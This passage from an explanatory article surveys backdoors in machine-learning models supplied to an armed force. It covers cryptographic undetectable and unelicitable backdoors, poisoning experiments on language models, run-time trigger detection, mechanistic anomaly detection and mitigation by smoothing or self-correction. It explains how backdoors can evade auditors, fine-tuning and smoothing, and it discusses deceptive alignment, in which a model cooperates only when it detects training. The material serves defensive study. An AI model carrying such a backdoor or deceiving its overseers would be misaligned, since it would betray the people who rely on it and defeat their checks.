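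The refusal has limits, though. Plain weights are also hard to understand, and a model with plain weights could contain another kind of backdoor. There is no exact test for whether weights are plain, because nobody can write down the distribution of weights that honest training produces in a deep network. A vendor could obfuscate a small part of an otherwise ordinary network and describe it as a watermark or a licence check. With today's methods, obfuscation would make that part much too large to overlook, but more efficient methods would make it easier to hide.

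The vendor might also respond by keeping the model on its own servers, which would leave the buyer worse off. The refusal is an adequate reply to this particular theorem if the buyer also insists on receiving the weights, but it provides no evidence that the model is clean.

### Backdoors that an auditor cannot elicit

Eliciting a backdoor means finding an input that triggers the hidden behaviour. Testers often examine language models this way, by trying many prompts or by using the weights to search for prompts that produce a forbidden answer. A backdoor is unelicitable if no efficient search of this kind can find a trigger, though an auditor may still be able to see that the model contains a backdoor.

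For example, anyone who reads the weights can detect the signature backdoor, but eliciting the hidden behaviour requires the signing key. If honest models never show the hidden behaviour, an undetectable backdoor must also be unelicitable, because an auditor who elicited the behaviour would have detected the backdoor.

Draguns, Gritsevskiy, Motwani and Schroeder de Witt presented *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* at NeurIPS in 2024. Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reports that they write cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. They claim that even an auditor with white-box access cannot elicit the backdoor. Kaneko classes this as a claim of unelicitability and reserves "undetectability" for the 2022 constructions. Kaneko also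 notes that the weights can still be inspected, even if nobody can efficiently recover the trigger rule from them.

The claim therefore does not rule out an audit that looks for the cryptographic circuit itself. Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce such a circuit, so an armed force that found one could reject the model without seeing a trigger. But if testers tried a million prompts and saw no disloyal answer, that would be almost no evidence against such a backdoor.

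### Language models with ordinary training

No known proof shows that a trainer can hide a backdoor from a white-box auditor in an ordinarily trained, unobfuscated language model. Kalavasis and colleagues think it "unlikely" that such backdoors are possible for arbitrary training methods. The white-box proofs of 2022 don't apply here, because they rely on comparing a suspect model's weights with a known random distribution. The lack of a proof does not help an auditor find a backdoor, since a model can be very hard to inspect even if no one has proved that it is.

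Kaneko proves a result in the defender's favour for poisoning, a common attack in which the attacker plants a backdoor only by adding examples to the training data, as the *BadNets* attack did with street signs. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and the training procedure gets information about this rule only through the examples' labels. The question is whether the rule could be as hard to reconstruct as a signing key.

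Plotters who can only slip documents into the training data can't install a signature checker. To install one this way, training would have to learn the rule for recognising triggers from labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers about as accurately. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule from examples, the attacker's training can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

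Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. Half of all lists were triggers in both cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives accuracy on new lists, in per cent, after training with 10,000 triggers:

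| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91 | 91 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 89 | 86 | 50 | 51 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 85 | 50 | 51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 93 | 51 | 50 |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models reached 82% to 87% accuracy on the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short to make the rule hard for every algorithm, but the rule was hard for the training method both sides used. Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a pattern of word choice. On these attacks, the attacker's average accuracy was 79% to 90%, and the defender's was 80% to 88%.

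In these tests, the defender received correctly labelled triggers. In another experiment, the defender had to find the triggers by using an existing tool, Piccolo, to search the backdoored model for likely strings. The backdoor activated only when a prompt contained every string in a secret set. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many. With ten, most runs failed even when the defender had 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact sentence that the attacker had trained the model to produce, which an auditor looking for a planted allegiance would not usually know.

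Kaneko's theorem covers only reconstructing a rule, so it does not show that an auditor can detect a poisoned model or elicit its backdoor. It also does not cover attackers who edit the weights, choose the random numbers in training or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key. A contractor's own staff could do any of these. Even against an outsider who can only poison the data, the defender needs about as many representative triggers as the attacker used in training. Attackers who saved their backdoor for a single occasion would leave the defender no triggers to collect beforehand.

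## Catching the trigger when it is used

An auditor examines a model before anyone uses it. But to exploit a backdoor, an attacker must eventually send the model a trigger, and a defender who is monitoring the inputs can then examine the trigger as well as the model. Run-time detection means deciding, as each input arrives, whether it is a trigger.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center modelled this task as a game between an attacker and a defender. They found that a defender with unlimited computing power can catch triggers that are rare enough, but that an attacker can again use cryptography to defeat a defender with limited computing power.

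### The rules of the game

The game concerns models that answer 0 or 1, and it treats each model as a function from inputs to answers. It has five steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f. The function must come from an agreed class, such as all networks with a certain architecture.
2. A referee draws one input, x\*, at random from the distribution. This is the trigger.
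3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x\*, but it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input or f\* with x\*.
5. The defender says which of the two it was.

The defender has white-box access to the function, knows ε, and can run the function on any number of other random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. If some method wins at least 99% of the time against every attacker, the class is defendable with 99% confidence.

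In the vehicle example, f is an honest classifier and x\* is one image of a hostile truck. The plotters deliver f\*, which labels that image as friendly. If ε is one in a million, f\* agrees with f on at least 999,999 of every million ordinary images.

This backdoor is more limited than the earlier ones. The attacker builds it around one image that the referee has drawn, whereas the owner of a signature backdoor can turn any image into a trigger after delivering the model. According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which studies a related game, the attacker's freedom to choose the distribution makes defence harder, but the attacker has no influence over which trigger is drawn from it.

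### Why the trigger must be random

If attackers could choose the trigger, they would take two functions that agree almost everywhere and choose an input on which the functions differ. Either function could be the original, so the defender would have no basis for deciding whether that input was a trigger.

The referee must also draw the trigger after the attacker has chosen f. Christiano and colleagues show why, using functions that each return 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Suppose the inputs are 20-bit strings, about a million in all, and equally likely. An attacker who saw the trigger x\* first could choose an f that returns 1 on x\* and an f\* that returns 0 on x\* and 1 on some other random input. These functions disagree on only two of the million or so inputs. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender receives a function that returns 1 on one random input, along with an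 unrelated random input. The two cases look the same, so the defender can only guess.

This trick fails under the actual rules. The attacker commits to an f that outputs 1 on some input before the referee draws x\*, so f almost certainly outputs 0 on x\*. The backdoored function must output 1 on x\*, and only one function in the class does so. The defender can therefore raise the alarm whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input. An honest function would cause a false alarm only about once in a million inputs.

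### VC dimension and PAC learning

How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. Flexibility is usually measured by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is 3, there are three inputs for which the class contains all eight patterns of outputs, but no four inputs for which it contains all sixteen. The simple functions above have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them outputs 1 on more than one input. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's plain-language companion to the paper.

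The VC dimension also determines how many examples a learner needs. In 1984, Leslie Valiant defined probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC learner receives random inputs and an unknown function's answers to them, and must produce a function that gives nearly the same answers. "Approximately" allows a small error rate, and "probably" allows a small chance that an unlucky sample makes the learner fail. The learner must succeed for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs. An efficient learner may take longer if the user demands more accuracy or reliability.

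### Relearning the model and taking a vote

Theorem 4.1 gives the best confidence that a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve. If the class has VC dimension d, some method wins with probability at least

1 − 15dε

and no method can guarantee more than

1 − ½(d − 1)ε

A defender can always win half the time by guessing, so a bound below 50% is of no use. For a class with a VC dimension of 100, the formulas give:

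| Share of inputs on which f\* may differ from f | Win rate that the theorem guarantees | Highest win rate that any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% (no better than guessing) | 95.05% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.85% | 99.995% |

Rarer triggers are therefore easier for this defender to catch, though they are harder to catch in ordinary testing because a test set is less likely to contain them. Christiano and colleagues explain that a function that differs from f on so few inputs must be a "strange" member of its class. The defender can construct a more normal function close to it and check whether the two agree on the given input.

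The defender trains that function on the suspect function's outputs for random inputs. The defender then compares the two functions' outputs on the given input and treats a disagreement as a sign of a trigger. This requires no correctly labelled data and no examples of triggers.

The sample size is difficult to choose. If the sample is too small, the new function will make many mistakes, but if it is too large, it will probably include some inputs on which f\* differs from f, and the new function may learn the backdoor too. With d = 100 and ε at one in a million, the proof uses samples of 200,000 inputs. The best learner's error rate is then at most 0.05%, but the chance that a sample contains an altered answer can be as high as 20%.

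The defender reduces this second risk by repeating the process with fresh samples and taking a majority vote. After about 2,800 repetitions, the chance that altered answers have affected a quarter of the votes is below one in a million. The learner's own mistakes still cause false alarms on at most 0.1% of clean inputs and missed detections on at most 0.2% of triggers. The two limits average 0.15%, which gives the 99.85% in the table.

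The game presents a trigger half the time, but an armed force might receive only one a year. If it processed 10,000 images a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce ten false alarms a day, and the real trigger would be one alarm among several thousand that year.

One attacker strategy sets an upper limit on the defender's success. The attacker finds d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, gives d − 1 of them a probability of ε each, and sets f's answers on them at random. If the referee draws one of those d − 1 inputs as the trigger, the attacker reverses f's answer there and changes nothing else. The altered answers look just as random as the originals, so the defender has to guess whether f was changed. The referee draws such an input with probability (d − 1)ε and half of the guesses are wrong, so the defender fails with probability at least (d − 1)ε/2.

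For networks of realistic size, the guarantee requires extremely rare triggers. If a network with ten million weights has a VC dimension of about ten million, the theorem guarantees better results than guessing only if f\* differs from f on fewer than one input in 300 million. For 99% confidence, they must differ on fewer than one in 15 billion. The Alignment Research Center notes that estimates based on VC dimension are notoriously pessimistic for neural networks. Networks usually learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires, and a defence that works by learning would benefit too.

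*SpecGuard* (2026) compares models in a similar way without retraining anything. Some systems speed up a large language model by letting a smaller draft model propose the next words, which the large model then accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* treats an unusually low acceptance rate as a sign that a trigger has made the large model's output diverge from the draft model's predictions. In its main experiments, at most 0.3% of prompts with triggers had acceptance rates in the normal range. The method may fail if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, because both models then produce the same malicious answer. A buyer who got both models from one contractor could not rule out a shared backdoor.

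### Sampling models near the suspect one

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defence in which the defender picks a random function close to the suspect one, instead of training a new one from scratch. The probability of picking a given function falls exponentially with the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the suspect function. If the two functions give different answers on the input being checked, the defender raises the alarm.

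The neighbourhood must be small enough that its members mostly agree with f, and large enough that the neighbourhoods of f and f\* are nearly the same. Then it hardly matters which of the two functions the defender started from. The guarantee is weaker than that of Theorem 4.1 by only a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues think this approach is more promising against real backdoors because it needs one draw instead of many rounds of training, and a defender might approximate it by making small random changes to the suspect model's weights.

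In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test a detector that also changes the weights slightly but looks for a different warning sign. The defender needs a small set of trusted inputs on which the model behaves normally. The detector samples many slightly altered versions of the model and records how strongly each one still supports the original answers. If the same internal processes produce the answers to a new input and to the trusted inputs, support for those answers should rise and fall together across the altered versions. A weak correlation suggests that a different process produced the answer to the new input.

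The method rests on the argument that a hidden mechanism must occupy parts of the weights that can change without affecting normal answers, since otherwise it would lower the model's accuracy. On BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of attacks on image classifiers, the detector averaged an effectiveness rating of 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it ranked a random input containing a trigger as more suspicious than a random clean input at least 98% of the time, even when the models' makers had disguised the traces that triggers leave in the internal features. These are good results against known attacks, but they don't guarantee that the detector would work against a backdoor designed to evade it.

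### Defenders with limited computing power

The learner in Theorem 4.1 takes exponential time, so no real defender could run it on a large model. Christiano and colleagues therefore define a class as efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method can reach any desired confidence when ε is small enough.

Every class with an efficient PAC learner meets this definition, because the defender can use that learner in the voting method. Some classes meet it without having an efficient PAC learner, at least in the random oracle model, where everyone can consult an idealised source that gives a random but fixed answer to every question. Christiano and colleagues construct such a class, in which each function reads its answers from a different part of this source. Any two functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f\* close enough to f, and the defender wins by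 never raising an alarm. The class has no efficient PAC learner because an efficient learner can't predict random answers it hasn't seen.

This example is artificial because the rules give the attacker no way to insert a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues fix this by allowing each function one exception, an input on which its answer may differ from the random source. The attacker can use the exception as a backdoor, but it is written openly in the function's description. The defender only has to check whether the given input is the exception, which is still much easier than learning the function.

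The link between learning and defence gives no general guarantee for neural networks. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), efficient PAC learning is impossible for circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size, if factoring certain large numbers is hard on average. Under similar assumptions, it is also impossible for circuits with a fixed number of layers of majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, so it is a simple version of a neural network unit.

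Training often works in practice, and relearning a particular vehicle classifier might work too. But a defender who wants a guarantee for every network of this kind would need a method that doesn't depend on learning. Christiano and colleagues ask whether logarithmic-depth circuits are efficiently defendable by any method, and the question still appears to be open.

### A trigger that no efficient defender can recognise

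Theorem 5.5 states that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. Kalavasis and colleagues used obfuscation to hide a backdoor from someone who has only the model. In Theorem 5.5, the defender also has the trigger but still can't efficiently recognise it.

The proof uses a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and an input and returns a bit. Its outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. Some pseudorandom functions let the key's owner "puncture" the key at one input. The punctured key gives the correct output on every other input, but someone who has only that key can't predict the output at the punctured input better than by guessing. Cryptographers can build such functions from any one-way function.

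The attacker's original function f is an obfuscated program that contains the full key. Once the referee has drawn x\*, the attacker punctures the key at x\* and writes a second program. This program uses the punctured key on every input except x\*, where it returns a stored bit that is the opposite of f's answer. The attacker then obfuscates this program to produce f\*, which differs from f only at x\*.

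To show that an efficient defender can't tell f and f\* apart, the proof introduces an intermediate program. It contains the punctured key, like f\*, but its stored bit is f's correct answer:

- The intermediate program gives the same answers as f on every input, so after obfuscation no efficient defender can tell it from f, even if the defender knows x\*.
- The intermediate program differs from f\* only in the stored bit. A defender who could tell them apart would be able to predict the pseudorandom answer at x\* from the punctured key, which is infeasible.

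Therefore, no efficient defender can tell f from f\*. Having x\* as the input doesn't help, because x\* was itself drawn at random, and an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

If the inputs have 256 bits, f\* differs from f on about one input in 10⁷⁷. By Theorem 4.1, a defender with unlimited computing power would win almost every time, so only the defender's limited computing power protects the attacker.

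The theorem rules out a method that works for all circuits, but it does not show that an attacker can hide a trigger this way in a useful model. The original function in the proof gives outputs that look random, so it would be useless as a vehicle classifier. The attack also needs obfuscation, which is far from practical, though the Alignment Research Center suggests that a "private" puncturable function might be enough on its own. Kaneko points out that the attacker in this proof chooses the function directly, which someone who can only poison training data never does.

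*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no filter can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones if the filter uses less computing power than the model and can't see the model's weights.

A defence can sometimes be made stronger by running extra computation after an input arrives. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) constructs tasks with many valid answers for which such a defence is provably stronger than any fixed model published in advance. The result relies on cryptographic assumptions. It concerns inputs designed to fool an honestly trained model, so it does not show that extra computation would expose a planted backdoor.

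### Looking at how the model reached its answer

Relearning uses only a model's answers. Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the way the model computed its answer, and they give one that works for decision trees.

A decision tree consists of yes-or-no questions about individual bits of the input. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the tree's output. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after k different questions receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. The defence counts the questions on the input's path and raises an alarm if there are too many.

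Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants 99% confidence. The method raises an alarm if the input reaches a leaf that receives no more than one input in 100,000. Such a leaf is at the end of a path of at least 17 questions, whereas every path in a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has only ten. Since there are at most 1,000 leaves, these rare leaves together receive at most 1% of inputs, so at most 1% of inputs cause false alarms.

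Triggers, however, nearly always reach deep leaves. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that shares a leaf with x\* in both trees, so these inputs make up at most a fraction ε of the total. The guarantee here requires ε to be below one in ten billion. In the original tree, the random input x\* almost always reaches a fairly common leaf. Its leaf in the backdoored tree must therefore be very rare, because otherwise the two trees would disagree too often.

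This check takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no other inputs. Any learner would have to look at many examples, so defence is faster than learning for decision trees. The proof relies on all inputs being equally likely, which isn't true of images.

One might hope to do something similar for other models by looking for unusual events inside them. A Boolean formula, for example, consists of AND and OR gates, and a defender could check whether an input gives some gate a combination of values that random inputs rarely produce. Thomas Read found a backdoor that defeats this check. With four input bits, the original formula is

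x₃x₄

and the backdoored formula is

((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃

Here, ab means "a and b", and ∨ means "or". The second formula expands to x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₃x₄, so the two formulas disagree only when the first three bits are 1 and the last is 0.

The same pattern works for any number of bits. With 64 bits, the formulas disagree on one input in 2⁶⁴. Read's version mixes the last bit into every step, so each gate receives every combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, and the trigger causes no rare event at any gate. A backdoor written in the obvious way would include a part that tests whether the first 63 bits are all 1, and a defender would easily notice when that test succeeded. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender could first rewrite the formula to expose the rare test, but they don't give a general method.

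The idea of judging an answer by its cause goes back to the Alignment Research Center's earlier *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The model might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. The output is the same in both cases, so a defender would have to look at how the model arrived at it to tell the cases apart.

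Attempts to catch triggers in use have had mixed results with language models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) trained detectors on models' internal features and found that the detectors worked well on some tasks but not all. Unlike most backdoor detectors, these did not assume that a rare codeword or pattern causes the unusual behaviour.

The Alignment Research Center is trying to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks automatically. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who leads the centre, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems broadly surpass people. He expects that explanations exist for nearly everything a network does, but thinks finding them will probably be impractical.

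### When the trigger is not random

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns to cooperate when it detects signs that it is in training and to stop when those signs are missing. In the analogy, f is a model that always cooperates, f\* is the deceptive model, and x\* is an input on which f\* stops cooperating.

Christiano and colleagues say the analogy between backdoored and deceptive models breaks down at the random trigger. The inputs on which a deceptive model misbehaves depend on how it reasons about its situation, and are not drawn at random from a distribution. The voting method works largely because random samples are likely to miss a random trigger, so its success may not carry over. Relearning could reproduce the deception, because a similar training process produced it in the first place. Christiano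 and colleagues think mechanistic defences might do better, because the part of the model that detects whether it is in training might be visible when it becomes active.

The first problem also applies to a planted allegiance, because the plotters choose the trigger. An image with a signature in its last bits, or one of a truck with an unusual paint pattern, is not a random draw from the images that an armed force normally collects. A set of relearned classifiers would probably ignore the signature and label the truck hostile, and their disagreement with the backdoored model would expose the trigger. But the theorem does not guarantee this, because it covers only inputs from the distribution on which the defender trained the new models.

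The second problem is less serious for a planted allegiance. If the armed force does the retraining with its own code and random numbers, no attacker takes part. The backdoor could then carry over only if the suspect model's answers on the sampled inputs revealed enough for the new model to learn it.

Even in the proof that uses obfuscation, a defender could detect the trigger with records of how the attacker built the model. If those records included the original, unpunctured key, the defender could compute the correct answer for any input and compare it with the model's answer, which would differ only on the trigger. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, concludes that defenders should examine the training data and watch the model during training to see when a backdoor appears. The Alignment Research Center proposes a version of the game in which the defender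 sees every step of the attacker's computation. A dishonest contractor would not volunteer a secret key, so an armed force could rely on such records only if it could check that they were complete and genuine.

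## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to remove a backdoor that no auditor can detect. Mitigation means making a model safe to use without deciding whether it has a backdoor, so the buyer can give every model the same treatment. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

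Treating a model can, however, lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs, especially if the buyer has few labelled examples. For this reason, *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) recommends mitigation only after a detector has flagged the model. A buyer who fears an undetectable backdoor can't rely on a detector, and so has to treat every model from a suspect source or none. Choudhary and colleagues conclude from their own attack that researchers should invest in mitigation that works without detection.

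### Training the model further

The simplest approach is to train the delivered model a little more on the buyer's own data, which may disrupt the backdoor and takes far less work than training a new model. The usual method is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer calculates how fast the loss, a measure of the model's errors, would change if only that weight changed slightly. These rates make up the gradient. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, or leaves them unchanged if the gradient is zero.

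Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 (Theorem 5.7) that a trainer can convert any network into one whose gradient is always zero. The new network gives the same answers as the old one, has one extra layer and is about three times as large. Gradient descent cannot change it, whatever data and loss function the buyer uses.

The trainer puts three identical copies of the network side by side and lets them vote. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and a final unit outputs 1 if

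v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2

Suppose all three copies output 1. Changing one weight in the first copy can at most turn its output to 0, and the total of 2 still exceeds the threshold. In the final unit, the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 3, or any one of the three coefficients could fall from 1 to −½, without changing the result of a unanimous vote. No single weight can affect the answer, so every entry in the gradient is zero. If the original network had a backdoor, all three copies have it, so it survives too.

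This construction is artificial. The proof uses units that jump between 0 and 1, but the networks people train with gradient descent have units that respond gradually. Even without the copies, a network of jumping units has a zero gradient for almost all settings of its weights. A buyer would notice that training had changed nothing, and on opening the file would see three identical copies and a vote. The theorem also covers only losses that depend on the network's answers. Many training programs add a penalty for large weights, which would change the weights regardless of the answers.

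The signature backdoor survives because the extra training doesn't change its signature checker. The buyer has no triggers, so the training uses only inputs that the checker rejects. If the checker ends in a ReLU, its output for these inputs is zero and stays zero when any of its weights changes slightly. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, and gradient descent adjusts only the classifier.

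Neither argument applies to the backdoors hidden in random weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove nothing about what happens to them when training changes the first layer. The three-copy construction doesn't answer this question, because an auditor would recognise the three identical copies, which honest training would not produce. For the attack by Choudhary and colleagues on deep networks, the only evidence is their mixed results with fine-tuning.

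### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

Smoothing changes how the buyer runs the model without changing its weights. The buyer makes many copies of an input x, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on every copy and averages the scores. A trigger that relies on a small, precise change to x should then have little effect, because noisy copies of the changed input look much like noisy copies of the original.

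Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this method for models whose scores lie between −1 and +1. The noise added to each of the d input numbers comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. By their formula, about 1,000 runs are enough to get within 0.1 of the exact average with a probability of more than 98%, however large the input is. Their Theorem 7.1 makes two promises about the exact average:

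- If two inputs are a distance r apart, their smoothed scores differ by at most about 3.84 · r/σ. This holds for every model, however maliciously someone designed it.
- Smoothing raises the model's average error by at most 2Lσ√d. This requires that the correct score changes by at most L per unit of distance and that inputs are spread evenly over some region.

More noise therefore neutralises longer triggers but can reduce accuracy more. In the paper's example, L is at most 1/d^(3/4), the model's average error is ε, and the buyer sets σ to ε · d^(1/4). The error after smoothing is then at most 3ε, and no change shorter than about σ/15 can move the score by more than ¼.

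For a million input numbers and ε = 0.1, the noise level σ is about 3.2, the error may rise to 0.3, and the guarantee covers changes of length up to about 0.2. If the inputs are bits, flipping one is a change of length 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover even a single flip. According to the paper, an attacker would need on the order of √d flips, but that describes how the number grows with d, and at a million inputs the constants offset the growth. A tighter calculation would raise the safe length to about 1, which is one flip. The shortest trigger in the earlier table for the cosine backdoor had a length of 11. To limit that trigger's effect to ¼, the buyer would need a σ of about 173. The bound on the added error would then be about 11, but the error can't exceed 2 on this scale, so the theorem would guarantee nothing about accuracy.

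These are worst-case bounds, and a real model may tolerate more noise. Since the first promise needs no assumptions, a buyer can choose σ, smooth the model and measure its accuracy on labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in which several ordinary networks still worked well after similar smoothing. The promise limits changes in the score, but a label can still flip if the smoothed score is close to zero, so a cautious buyer would have a person review those cases.

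An attacker who knows σ can choose triggers that change the input by much more than the noise does. An error-correcting code can also make the signature backdoor tolerate noise that is small compared with the trigger. In the extreme case, enough noise to stop the backdoor would make the model useless on clean inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a buyer should be able to spot very large changes by other means. That would be hard in the vehicle example, where a painted pattern can alter thousands of pixel values and still look like ordinary paint.

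Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make the more basic objection that a dishonest trainer can pick one input in advance and make the model wrong on everything near it. This region is such a tiny share of all inputs that measured accuracy hardly changes, but it contains nearly every noisy copy of the chosen input, so averaging the model's scores over those copies also gives a wrong answer. The 2022 theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that nearby inputs get similar scores, not that the scores are correct. Smoothing can stop a key-holder from flipping the label of an arbitrary image with a tiny change, but it can't stop someone who has arranged for the model to treat one particular vehicle as friendly from every angle.

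### Asking the model about something else

The alternative in the 2024 paper is to run the model on random inputs from the whole range and work out the answer from its outputs. This builds on self-correction, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s for programs that are right on most but not all inputs.

Suppose an addition program is wrong on 15% of questions, chosen at random, and a user needs 20 + 30. The user picks a random number, say 7, asks the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then asks it to add the answers, 27 and 23. Each question is effectively random, so all three answers are right at least 55% of the time. If the user repeats this with other random numbers, the most common result will almost certainly be 50, even if the program is wrong about 20 + 30.

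Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the idea to models that estimate a number. Suppose a model estimates how many litres of fuel a convoy needs, and the correct amount is 50, plus 20 per truck and 3 per tonne of cargo. Plotters want a loyal convoy of 4 trucks and 10 tonnes to run out of fuel, so they have made the model answer 60 for it instead of the correct 160.

The defender doesn't ask about that convoy. Instead, the defender picks a random one, say 6 trucks and 20 tonnes, and then a second one on the straight line that runs from the real convoy through the random one, say 7 trucks and 25 tonnes. The model answers 230 and 265. One step along this line (1 truck and 5 tonnes) therefore adds 35 litres, and the real convoy is two steps back from the first random one:

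230 − 2 × 35 = 160

The defender repeats this with many random pairs and takes the median. An attacker can do little to distort the result, because each point in a pair, taken separately, is an ordinary random input. To make the median wrong, the attacker would have to make the model wrong on a sizeable share of all inputs, and it would then fail an accuracy test.

The paper gives a sampling rule that makes both points evenly distributed over the whole range that the model handles while keeping them on a line with the real input. If the model were instead queried at a random input u and at the real input minus u, as in the addition example, the second point might lie outside that range, and its distribution would depend on an input that the attacker chose.

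### What counts as a clean answer

The 2024 paper defines two kinds of mitigator. A global mitigator produces a clean model, which the buyer uses in place of the suspect one. A local mitigator takes a single input and returns the answer that a clean model would give, as in the convoy example. Both run the suspect model without looking at its weights and may also use correctly labelled examples.

A mitigator is secure if, whatever accurate model it starts from, its output is almost the same as that of a model drawn from a clean reference distribution that depends only on the task. For the global mitigator, "almost the same" means that the total variation distance is negligible. For the local one, it means that the answer to every input, including one an attacker picked, is within a stated tolerance of the clean answer, except with negligible probability. The paper treats any dishonest way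 of choosing among accurate models as a backdoor, so the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Mitigation depends on two conditions. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the buyer can check with random labelled examples. The task must belong to a family that the mitigator can handle, which the buyer generally has to take on trust. A mitigator must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since a buyer with the resources to train one would not need the suspect model.

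Here nature sets the task and the attacker chooses the input, as plotters who had planted an allegiance in a model would. In the run-time detection game of Christiano and colleagues, these roles are reversed.

Mitigation also removes real exceptions that the model has learned. If convoys with exactly 10 tonnes really did need less fuel, and the model had learned this, the local mitigator would erase that pattern along with any backdoor.

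### The tasks it covers

The paper proves results for three families of tasks. In the first, the correct answers are almost a linear function of n input numbers. The local mitigator for this family needs no labelled examples, and the number of times it runs the suspect model does not grow with n. Learning a linear function from scratch takes on the order of n labelled examples.

However, this method magnifies small errors. In the convoy example, if the model had answered 231 instead of 230, the estimate would have been 163, so an error of 1 litre would have become 3. The problem is much worse with many inputs, because almost all of a high-dimensional region lies close to its edge. With n = 1,000, half of the random points along such a line lie between 99.86% and 99.97% of the way from the real input to the edge. The two points are then very close together compared with their distance from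 the real input, so a slight error in the model's answer at either point causes a large error in the estimate.

Theorem 7.1 of the 2024 paper guarantees corrected answers accurate to within δ only if the suspect model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on at least 99% of inputs, where n is the number of variables in each input. With 1,000 variables and a tolerance of 10 litres, the model would have to be accurate to within half a millilitre. The attacker can also choose where the corrected answer falls within the tolerance.

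A second version prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down. It uses some labelled examples to measure any systematic error in the suspect model, and assumes the noise in the correct labels is random rather than malicious. Errors grow by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n. For a million inputs, ignoring constants, that is about 250,000 instead of a million.

In the second family, the correct answers are almost a polynomial of degree k in the inputs, which can include their squares and products. The mitigator queries the model at k + 1 points on a line through the real input, fits a curve to the answers and reads off the value at the real input. With n inputs, errors grow by a factor on the order of (nk²)^k, which is about 16 million for 1,000 inputs and degree 2. A better method is unlikely to avoid this growth, because the paper shows that errors must grow roughly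 like n^k in a closely related problem.

The third family has a global mitigator. Its inputs are lists of n values, each +1 or −1, and any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of some of them. The majority vote of three inputs, for example, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

A function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight in this sum has an absolute value of at least τ, where τ can be as large as ½. The family includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs.

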